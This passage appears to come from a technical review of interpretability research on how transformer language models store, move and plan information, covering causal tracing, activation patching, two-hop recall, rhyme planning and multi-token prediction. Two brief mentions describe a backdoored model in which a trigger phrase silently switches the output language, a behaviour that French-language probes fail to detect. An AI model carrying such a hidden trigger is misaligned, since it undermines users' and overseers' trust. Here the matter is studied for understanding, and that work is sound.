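recovery = (patched − damaged) / (normal − damaged) × 100

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the damaged run and 0.5 after the patch, the recovery is 50 percent.

Patching also works in the other direction. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of questions that need several facts, puts single damaged states into a normal run and measures how much probability the correct answer loses. The two directions can disagree. Suppose that the answer depends on two states, A and B:

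| What the answer needs | Restore only A in the damaged run | Damage only A in the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | the answer returns | the answer stays |
| Both A and B | the answer stays wrong | the answer is lost |

Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, and damaging it tests whether the model can do without it.

### Causal tracing and the early site

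In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to look for facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, damages only the subject of a sentence. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the token embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored one state at a time to its undamaged value.

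Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring states in the last layers at the last position also worked well, as expected, because the prediction is read out there. Meng and colleagues called these two regions the early site and the late site.

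Restoring only the MLP outputs at the last subject token had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for restoring only the attention outputs. At the last position, attention was more important.

In a further test, the researchers restored a state at the last subject token but kept the MLPs above it at their damaged values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Apparently, the low states contained the subject's name, which the MLPs above still had to turn into facts, while the higher states already contained those facts.

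Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP layer to make it return a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. This method, called ROME, made the model give the new answer 99.8 percent of the time on a standard test. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 percent, so the success rate alone is weak support for the proposal.

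### Enrichment and extraction

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not how the information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this movement by blocking attention. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they stopped the last position from attending to "Beats Music" over a range of layers and measured how much less probable "Apple" became. They used about 1,200 facts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

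Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which state the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent and had its greatest effect in lower layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first, and then the answer from the subject.

**Subject enrichment** is the build-up of facts at the subject's last token. The researchers read that position with the logit lens and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose with depth to nearly 50 percent. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the readings for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers cut the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it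 by less than 30 percent.

The causal mask helps explain why the model stores so many facts at the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation, so its state can't depend on which relation follows. In "The capital of Japan is", the relation comes first, so the state at "Japan" can be more specific, as Tuomi's subtraction of "currency" prompts from "capital" prompts suggested.

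In **attribute extraction**, the last position gets the one fact it needs. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each attention update at the last position and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the facts, compared with 31.3 percent for the MLP updates. When they blocked attention to the subject, the rate for attention updates fell to 30.2 percent.

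Attention did more than copy the most prominent word in the subject's state, since the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average when extraction happened. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, there was an attention head whose weights, read through the embedding matrix, linked that subject to that answer. Some factual knowledge may therefore be stored in the attention weights rather than the MLPs.

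Blocking attention can miss some routes, because the information may have already reached the last position in an earlier layer. The researchers blocked several layers at once to reduce this problem, but this makes it harder to tell which layer each effect comes from. The share of related words may rise partly because the logit lens works better in later layers, though the blocking experiments don't depend on the lens.

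### What causal tracing localises

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers it identifies. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there.

The tracing effect and editing success were practically unrelated. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. Many facts also appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, even though the standard methods edit successfully within those layers.

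The edits scored 99 percent at layer 6 and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so the high scores are probably not the only reason for it.

These results count against using causal tracing to locate stored facts, but they don't refute using it to locate information during a run. Any layer that adds to the residual stream before attention reads the subject can change what it reads, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights stored the original fact.

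MLPs also may not have the same role in every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the expected effect in early MLPs, but restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

However, when Choe and colleagues kept those attention outputs at their damaged values, the effect of restoring a state hardly changed. They concluded that this test doesn't suppress attention properly, and they found evidence for attention's role when they set its outputs to zero instead. Alternatively, the restored information may not have needed to pass through those attention steps.

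*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that early attention contributed secondarily in a Qwen model, but the main early site was still in the MLPs. It is therefore unsettled which component matters most in Qwen. All four models in that study had an early site at the subject's last token and a late site where the model reads the answer.

Two of the four, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models without a causal mask. In a causal model, the last subject token is the natural place to assemble facts because no other subject token can attend to the whole name. Any token of the name could assemble them in a diffusion model, so the mask can't be the only reason for the early site's position. Dream's training started from a causal Qwen model, so it may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA's training started from scratch.

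### The handoff

The handoff is the first layer at which editing an earlier position no longer changes the answer, because later positions already hold the information they use from it. To find it, researchers replace the earlier position's state with one from another prompt, one layer at a time, and check where the answer stops changing.

Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, a prompt that asked for the capital of Russia, and replaced the state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they replaced the state at any layer up to 21, and "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. Around the same depth, copying the states at the tokens after the country began to change the answer more effectively than copying the country's own state.

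The earlier state keeps its information after the handoff. "Russia" may still be readable there at layer 30, but an edit at that layer can't change the information that later positions already received from it through attention in lower layers.

The layers at which information reaches the last position depend on the task. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies a backdoored model in which information about the trigger phrase reaches the last position gradually, between layers 3 and 7 of 32, so naming a single layer is a simplification. Copying also tests only the information that differs between the two prompts. The Russia and Japan prompts both require a capital, so the experiment can't show when that requirement becomes available at the last position.

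### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Zahedi and colleagues looked for an intermediate fact in Gemma-3-4B-it, using prompts that require two facts, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin" in two steps, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An earlier study had found such a two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

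They wrote 46 questions about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. The second set asked for the capital of the city's country. The model correctly answered 25 questions in the first set and 30 in the second. Most of its errors either gave an intermediate step, such as "Florida" for Tampa, or repeated the city. The experiments used only the questions it answered correctly.

**What the lenses show.** The researchers recorded the first layer at which each lens had the state or country among its top five words. These are the medians at the city's position:

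| Questions | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. cities, state | 7 | 22 |
| World cities, country | 15 | 24 |

For the U.S. questions, a wrong state taken from another question never entered the top five at this position. The top word at "Dallas" remained "Dallas" until layer 28, so a heatmap showing only the top word would have omitted "Texas" in most layers.

At the last position, "is", the J-lens first detected the state at a median of layer 23 and the capital at a median of layer 27. The state appeared before the capital in 92 percent of the U.S. questions, as expected if the model worked in two steps. In 77 percent of the world questions, the capital appeared no later than the country. Zahedi and colleagues say that a memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern.

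The researchers copied whole states from a run on the same question about Oakland, California, into the Dallas run. Copying the state at the city's position changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the state at the last position changed it only from layer 25 on. So the information that determines the answer passed to the last position at layer 25. "Texas" was already readable at the last position at layers 23 and 24, but replacing the whole state there at those layers didn't change the answer.

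The researchers then replaced "Texas" with "California" along a lens direction, as in the simpler capital prompts, but added four times the amount they removed, instead of twice. A swap counted as a success if the model named the new state's capital. In the single Dallas example, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 92 percent before the swap and "Sacramento" 89 percent afterwards.

| Swap | U.S. questions | World questions |
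|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city's position, J-lens direction | 92% | 98% |
| State or country at the city's position, logit lens direction | 38% | 25% |
| City name at the city's position | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last position | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The first row comes from layer 21 for the U.S. questions and layer 18 for the world questions. Random edits never succeeded. Swapping "Texas" for "California" worked more often than swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland", so the model seems to use the state stored at the city's position rather than look it up again from the city's name.

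On the Dallas question, the swap at the last position made the model say "California" instead of California's capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city's position and doesn't use the copy at the last position.

### Readable and used

Information in a hidden state is readable if some procedure can recover it, and used if the model's output depends on it. A lens tests only whether information is readable. Copying and swapping both test whether it is used, but they support different conclusions.

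Copying a whole state shows that it contains something that can change the answer. In the Oakland run, the state at the city's position may contain "Oakland", "California" and, if the model has memorised the link, "Sacramento", any of which could explain the new answer. Copying is most useful for finding the handoff and setting an upper limit on the effect of a smaller edit at the same place.

A swap changes much less than copying the whole hidden state, so its success is better evidence of what the later layers responded to. In this study, the swap worked about as often as the full copy, which suggests that the state or country accounted for most of the copy's effect. But the "California" direction may also carry some information about Sacramento. Making the same swap in questions about the state's governor or largest city would help test this. If the model then gave the correct Californian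 answers, the direction would have to represent the state and not just its capital.

The swap also doesn't show that the model normally takes this route. For the world questions, the lens readings suggested a memorised shortcut, yet swapping the country changed 98 percent of the answers. Either the order of the readings doesn't reliably indicate the route, or the model can use the country when an edit makes it unusually strong but normally relies on the shortcut. Removing the country without adding another would help decide between these explanations.

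A swap can fail because the model doesn't use the information or because the edit missed the form in which the model uses it. At the last position, the J-lens direction for "California" may mostly encourage the model to output that word, as the experiments with simple capitals suggested for positions near the output. The last position may also have received "Austin" by layer 25 in a form that neither lens can read. It is therefore less certain that the model doesn't use "Texas" at the last position than that it can use "Texas" at the city's position.

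The sample was also small. The 92 percent figure comes from 40 pairs drawn from 25 questions, so some questions must appear in several pairs. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 82 to 100 percent. All the questions had the same form and single-token answers, and all the two-hop results come from one model with 4 billion parameters. The study also excluded the 21 U.S. questions that the model got wrong, and the model may process those differently.

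A much smaller model shows how the choice of test can affect the conclusion. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer transformer to do its intermediate reasoning in six positions that hold vectors instead of words. Given three numbers, the model multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, taking the remainder after division by 50 each time. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16.

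The intermediate result could be read with the logit lens at all six positions, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. The researchers then changed the second input number and restored one state at a time. Restoring the first of the six positions recovered about 80 percent of the accuracy, and restoring the second recovered about 70 percent in the lower layers. Restoring any later position had no effect.

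The third and fourth positions also contained a usable copy. Liang and Pan blocked the answer position's attention to all of these positions except one, and most of the accuracy returned when that one was any of the first four. Restoring only the third or fourth may have failed because the incorrect values in the other positions outweighed it. A single failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a position is unused.

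A model can also use information that a readout fails to find. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies a backdoored model in which a trigger phrase switches the output from English to French. Probes trained to recognise French classify the middle-layer states at the last position as English, yet damaging that position at any layer stops the switch.

### When the second step comes too late

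If a model finds the intermediate fact only after several layers, the later layers may be unable to find the second fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation for wrong answers in six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

The researchers built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation, which made memorised shortcuts less likely. They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

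To read a hidden state, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a second prompt whose examples describe various people and things. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the state counts as containing him. At "Imagine", this worked for 41 to 78 percent of questions, depending on the model and on whether its answer was correct. The entity usually appeared in the early layers. These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B:

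| First sign of each step | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate entity readable at its source, such as "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the last position | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer readable at the last position | 13.5 | 17.2 |

For wrong answers, the last position seems to take information from "Imagine" before John Lennon is available there. However, the averages in each row cover different questions, because each method succeeds on only some of them. The test for passing information was also less strict for wrong answers, since blocking attention only had to change the text rather than destroy a correct answer. The pattern also did not hold in two of the six models, where the intermediate entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers than for correct ones.

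The stronger evidence comes from back-patching. Biran and colleagues took a state from a higher layer, put it into a lower layer at the same position of the same prompt, and let the model continue. The model then runs its lower layers again, this time on a result it has already computed. Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the wrong answers and, with suitable layers, could leave all the correct ones unchanged.

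These figures are upper limits, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. They show that many failed runs contained enough information for a correct answer, but nobody knows in advance which pair to choose, so this isn't a practical way to get correct answers.

*Hopping Too Late* also provides evidence on whether the last position needs its own copy of the intermediate entity. In three of the six models, the final answer became readable at the last position at an earlier average layer than the intermediate entity did. In Llama 3 70B, the averages for correct answers were layer 30.7 for the final answer and 35.2 for the intermediate entity. This fits Zahedi and colleagues' view that the model can fetch the answer directly from the earlier position, although the two averages again cover different questions.

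*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examined GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, on 100 two-step questions. It estimated the importance of each component and found three active regions: MLPs in layers 0 to 10, MLPs in layers 17 to 22, and attention and MLPs in layers 29 to 35. The paper suggests that the middle region may combine the two facts. This could explain why changing a fact in the early layers often corrects the answer to a direct question but not to one that needs the same fact as its second step. The estimates are for layers, not token positions, so they don't show where in the prompt the facts might be combined.

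### Where the information is in the prompt

The order of subject and relation seems to matter little for short facts. Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject, regardless of which the sentence mentioned first.

Long prompts may be different. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) gave the 12-layer GPT-2 a question with three or five documents, one of which contained the answer. The model was less accurate when that document was in the middle than when it came first or last.

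Kongmanee then used the logit lens to find the first layer where the correct token ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed there. With the relevant document in the middle, the correct token first ranked highest at about the same depth as before, but it took more layers to settle. The information may reach the last position at the same depth and then compete with words from the other documents, or it may arrive in several stages. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations, but copying states from the relevant document at each layer could show whether the information reaches the last position later. Kongmanee calls the results preliminary, and they come from one small, old model.

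### Punctuation, line breaks and turn markers

A full stop or question mark has little meaning of its own, but its position can attend to the whole sentence before it. The model could therefore store a result there, as Gurnee and colleagues' readings at full stops and line breaks suggested.

Zahedi and colleagues found the complete answer to a question at its question mark. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is, and told it to think step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 with the J-lens and from layer 27 with the logit lens.

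They repeated the test on 400 questions and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. The table shows how often the final answer ranked first at any layer and position before the reasoning began:

| Type of question | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% |

A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5 percent of the time on the first three types, and 16 to 20 percent of the time on ordering questions. The readings therefore reflect more than the kind of word the question asks for, except on ordering questions, where the model seems to need its written steps. The count combines all positions before the reasoning, so it doesn't show how often the answer appeared at the question mark, at an ordinary word or at a chat-template marker. The experiment included no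 edits, so it also doesn't show whether the model used the early answer.

In the simpler capital prompts, the country is followed by a line break, "A" and a colon. After the handoff, copying the states at these later positions changed the answer, but the researchers copied them all together, so the line break may have contributed nothing. Their approximate trace of the information led from the last position directly to the country.

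Training can give special markers a specific role. Liang and Pan trained a small model with one marker before its six reasoning positions and another before the answer. When they changed the second input number, restoring the state at the first marker after layer 2 recovered all the accuracy. When they changed the third number instead, restoring any of the six reasoning positions had no effect, but restoring the answer marker after layer 2 recovered all of it. The third number therefore goes directly to the answer marker, where the model combines it with the intermediate result. Training explicitly shaped the state at the answer marker to match that of a model that writes out its steps, so the markers in an ordinary chat template may not work this way.

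## Predicting more than one token ahead from a single position

GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The next-token prediction at "in" concerns only "New", but the hidden state there may also hold information about "York" and "City". If "in" is at position t, then "New", "York" and "City" are at positions t + 1, t + 2 and t + 3.

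Any state that predicts token t + 1 well also says something about token t + 2, because

p(token t + 2 | tokens 1 to t) = Σ p(v | tokens 1 to t) · p(token t + 2 | tokens 1 to t, then v),

where the sum runs over every possible token v at position t + 1. Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.8, and "York" follows "New" 90 percent of the time. "York" then has a probability of at least 0.72 as token t + 2, even if the model has computed nothing about it yet. To show that a state looks further ahead, a readout has to do better than a guess from the next token and common word pairs.

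### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to predict tokens t + 2 to t + 4 from one hidden state of GPT-J-6B. Their targets were the tokens that the model itself would generate. They compared four methods:

- **A linear map to the vocabulary** turns the state directly into one score per token.
- **A linear map to a later state** estimates the top-layer state at a later position, which the model's own output stage then decodes. It resembles a tuned lens aimed at another column.
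- **A fixed prompt** receives the state at its last position, in the same layer. One of the prompts was "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the model continues with "New York City", the state must have carried that information.
- **A learned prompt** works the same way but consists of ten vectors instead of words. Training adjusts the vectors, separately for each layer, to make the model reproduce the original continuation.

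The learned prompt worked best at layer 14. The table gives each method's accuracy for token t + 2 at that layer, depending on the length of the token at position t:

| Method | Under four characters | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Linear map to a later state | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| Learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% |

The paper's main result is an accuracy above 48 percent at some layers. The linear maps improved only slightly on a baseline that used just the frequencies of word pairs, which reached 20.1 percent. Accuracy for token t + 1 peaked at the last layer, but the learned prompt predicted later tokens best from the middle layers.

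Accuracy also depended on the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. The learned prompt correctly predicted token t + 2 in 26 percent of cases when that confidence was below 30 percent, and in 95 percent when it was above 90 percent. Names were no easier to predict than other text, and accuracy on them was 44, 42 and 37 percent for the three later tokens.

Two features of the test make the 48 percent look better than it is. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token of the text correctly, which are probably easier than average. The two prompt methods also receive the tokens between the transplanted state and the token being predicted. To predict "York", the model gets the transplanted state and then "New" as input, while the linear maps get only the state. The fixed prompts also received these tokens but scored close to the word-pair baseline,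 so "New" alone isn't enough in an unsuitable prompt. Testing a learned prompt without a transplanted state would show how much of the success comes from the state.

The learned prompt also lets the layers above the transplant process the state again, so it measures what GPT-J can derive from the state, which may be more than can be read from it directly. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on several newer models and found that, on general text, the probes' performance fell steadily as the distance to the target token increased.

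### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* offers two explanations for why a state contains information about later tokens. In **pre-caching**, the model computes features at position t that don't help predict the next token, because they will be useful at a later position. In **breadcrumbs**, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and these happen to be useful later too.

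In "The capital of France is", column 4 would be pre-caching if it looked up "Paris" even though its own task is to predict "is". It would be leaving breadcrumbs if it represented France as a country because that helps predict "is", and column 5 then used that representation to find the capital.

The paper separates the two with **myopic training**, which stops the loss at column 5 from adjusting the computation in columns 1 to 4. Column 5 can still attend to the earlier columns, but they are no longer trained to store information for it. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, and a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

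The researchers first built a task that needs pre-caching. Every position receives a random number x and a switch. The model has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. The sine of a position's own number never helps at that position, but computing ten sines at once is hard for a small model.

Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute each sine in advance, and linear probes could read the sine after the first layer. This held even when the switch was on at only 1 percent of positions, so about 90 percent of the sines were never needed. At that rate, the loss was 0.096 for the ordinary model, 1.10 for the myopic one, and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

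**GPT-2.** Natural text gave a much smaller gap. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on texts of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No attention to other positions | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model's perplexity was about 13 percent higher, but it kept 94 percent of the benefit that the ordinary model got from earlier positions. It did better than the ordinary model at the beginning of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, then fell behind as the text grew longer.

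Extensive pre-caching could still produce a small gap if the harm to predictions at present positions nearly cancelled the benefit at later ones. To test this, the researchers trained another model to predict only the next token while attending to states from the trained ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, which implies that pre-caching for later positions had raised the ordinary model's loss at present positions by only about 0.02.

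In Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic models grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The paper concludes that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. But the myopic versions started from ordinary pretrained weights and were only fine-tuned on 10 million short sequences, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is for a large model to replace features it has already learned.

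In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Their version of myopic training appears stricter. It blocks the training signal after the model has computed the keys and values, so losses at later positions can't affect how it learns to compute them, as they could in the earlier paper. This difference may account for some of the larger gap.

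Parts of speech and other grammatical features were about as readable in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones, so they don't seem to need pre-caching. The clearest sign of pre-caching was in a feature that recorded how far into the story a token was.

Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. The same weights run at every position, so a model may compute a feature where it is useless because the feature is useful somewhere else. They looked for this in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it also represented squares that didn't affect the next legal move, though less clearly than the others. Both circuit sharing and pre-caching had contributed to those representations during training. A state can therefore hold information that its own prediction doesn't need, even if the model didn't compute it for a later position.

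### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model myopically is expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a different test on Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, gave them a list of features. They removed one feature at a time from one position, and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

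Q = total change in all later predictions / change in the next-token prediction

Each change is a KL divergence. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the later ones by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, Q is (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) / 0.2 = 0.5. A high Q suggests the feature mainly affects predictions at later positions.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps from a single hidden state to tokens further ahead, and checked which features lay close to the directions the maps used most. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, these features should have had a high Q. Instead, closeness to those directions correlated negatively with Q at every distance tested, up to five tokens ahead. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

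The evidence is strong only for what a linear map can recover, and in GPT-J the learned prompts recovered about twice as much as linear maps. Many of the features with an extreme Q concerned code or other formal structure. A feature that records an open bracket may matter to predictions far ahead without indicating any of the next five tokens. So the result shows that predicting later tokens from a state is a poor way to measure pre-caching, but it doesn't show that pre-caching is rare in Gemma.

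### Planning horizons in grammar and path-finding

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a whole prompt's hidden states are informative, rather than those at one position. They used models of the size of GPT-3 Small, and a compression network that assigned one code from a limited set to all the prompt's states below the top layer. A second network gave a code to the top-layer state at each later position, which determines the token the model outputs there. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes:

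I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log(p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)))

The mutual information between two codes is zero if they are independent, and 1 bit if each has two equally likely values and they always match. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so the values can be used to see how information changes with distance, but not to compare how much planning different tasks involve.

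In sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten more tokens. Grammar mostly constrains nearby tokens, so a model would gain little from predicting further ahead.

The pattern was different for path-finding, where the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. On paths of this length, the prompt's states carried more information about the second intermediate node (8) than about the first (11). On paths with four intermediate nodes, the information stayed comparatively high throughout.

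Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. They also mention the simpler possibility that there is less uncertainty about the last intermediate node. The prompt lists each connection as a pair, so the candidates for that node appear beside the goal.

Each graph also had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, its prompt states had 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On the longer paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the model solved 60 percent of the problems, compared with 92 percent on the shorter ones.

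These results are all correlations. The prompt determines which paths are correct, so its hidden states would share information with the later outputs even if the model did most of the search while generating them. Replacing the prompt's hidden states with those from a prompt with a different graph would help test whether the later steps depend on them.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes are a convenient test because the planned word has to appear at the end of the line. In 2025, researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a couplet. When the line was going to end in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the line. The same features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead wrote a transition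 that suited another rhyme, "habit".

The researchers also injected features for a word of their choice. For the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the results were:

| Injected word | Second line |
|---|---|
| None | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| green | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| rabbit | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. |

In tests of "rabbit" and "green" on 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the injected word in 70 percent of cases. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the edit was strong enough to override the rhyme. The 70 percent measures how often the model can write towards an injected word, not how often it picks a word in advance when nobody interferes.

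According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the strongest evidence for planning is where the edit had to be made. In the original experiment, replacing the planned word changed the completion only when the researchers did it at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme.

Larger open models show some of the same signs. The probes in *Where's the Plan?* found information about the coming rhyme mainly at the last word of the first line and, only in larger models, at the line break. The signal at the last word is unsurprising, since that word determines the rhyme.

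*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) edited rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and some of the words before it.

If the model were composing a line towards a chosen last word, the earlier words in the line should make that word more likely. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes checking this by taking a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removing its last word and the rest of the poem, and having the model complete it. If the line was leading up to "trick", the model should produce that word more often than it does for comparable lines.

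A related test in Qwen3 found little sign of this. When the researchers gave the model the words it had written during the edit, but without the edit, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. With the edit in place, the new rhyme was as likely after the new words as after the original ones.

This fits a weaker form of planning, in which the model stores the sound to match and selects a matching word only when it reaches the end of the line. An edit at the end of the first line would then change the stored sound. The Claude results are harder to explain this way, because the features there represented particular words and influenced the text before those words.

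*Planning or Improvisation?* applied the Claude experiment's method to open models. When the edit stayed active for the whole line, the injected word came first in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines that contained it, and it never redirected the rhyme. The edit made the model say the word immediately, much like a push along a logit lens direction in Gemma. A feature can therefore make a model say "rabbit" without being one the model uses to plan for "rabbit".

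### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

The longest look-ahead is to the final answer when a model reasons in writing before answering. In the tests on Gemma-3-4B-it described earlier, Zahedi and colleagues found that this answer often ranked first at some point before the written reasoning began, except on ordering puzzles.

A search over every layer and position gives any plausible word many chances to rank first, so Zahedi and colleagues included a control. For each question, they also searched for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "Lisbon" where the answer was "Madrid", or "False" where it was "True". When there were several wrong answers, they counted the one that ranked highest. Even so, a wrong answer rarely ranked first, except on the ordering puzzles, where a wrong answer ranked first more often than the right one did.

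Counting the top five words instead of only the first hardly raised the success rate on the ordering puzzles. The right answer was in the top five for 10 percent of them with the logit lens and 16 percent with the Jacobian lens. For the one-fact questions, it was in the top five 96 percent of the time with either lens.

The study kept only questions the model answered correctly, so some groups were small. The model got 80 of the 100 one-fact questions right but only 44 of the 100 two-fact questions, and the answer reached the top rank early in only about 17 to 19 of those 44. Outside the ordering puzzles, an early answer typically appeared around layers 24 to 26 of 34, so the model had used most of its layers to find it.

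If a model works out "Canberra" at the question mark, even though this prompt asks it to reason first, it may be preparing to answer immediately, because answers in ordinary text often directly follow their questions. The early answer would then be a breadcrumb rather than a plan for the end of the reasoning.

Zahedi and colleagues propose testing whether the model uses the early answer by replacing it in the question's hidden states and checking what changes. If the written steps stayed the same and only the conclusion changed, the model would be relying on the early answer rather than on its steps. If nothing changed, the model would probably be working the answer out again as it writes.

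### Training on several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, training rewards look-ahead directly. The layers are shared, but the model has a separate output head for each of the next n tokens:

loss = − Σ log p_k(token t + k | tokens 1 to t), summed over positions t and over k = 1 to n

With n = 1, this is the ordinary next-token training loss. With n = 3, the state at "in" has to support predictions of "New", "York" and "City" at the same time.

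Each head's prediction doesn't depend on which tokens are chosen from the other heads. If a text is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the first head gives "New" and "Los" 50 percent each, and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Sampling from each head independently would then produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. A program can avoid this by using only the first head and generating one token at a time, or by treating the other heads' predictions as a draft for the model to check.

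Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models both ways and had all of them generate one token at a time. On path-finding, the share of correct paths was:

| Training | Two intermediate nodes | Four intermediate nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 92% | 60% |
| Several tokens | 88% | 85% |

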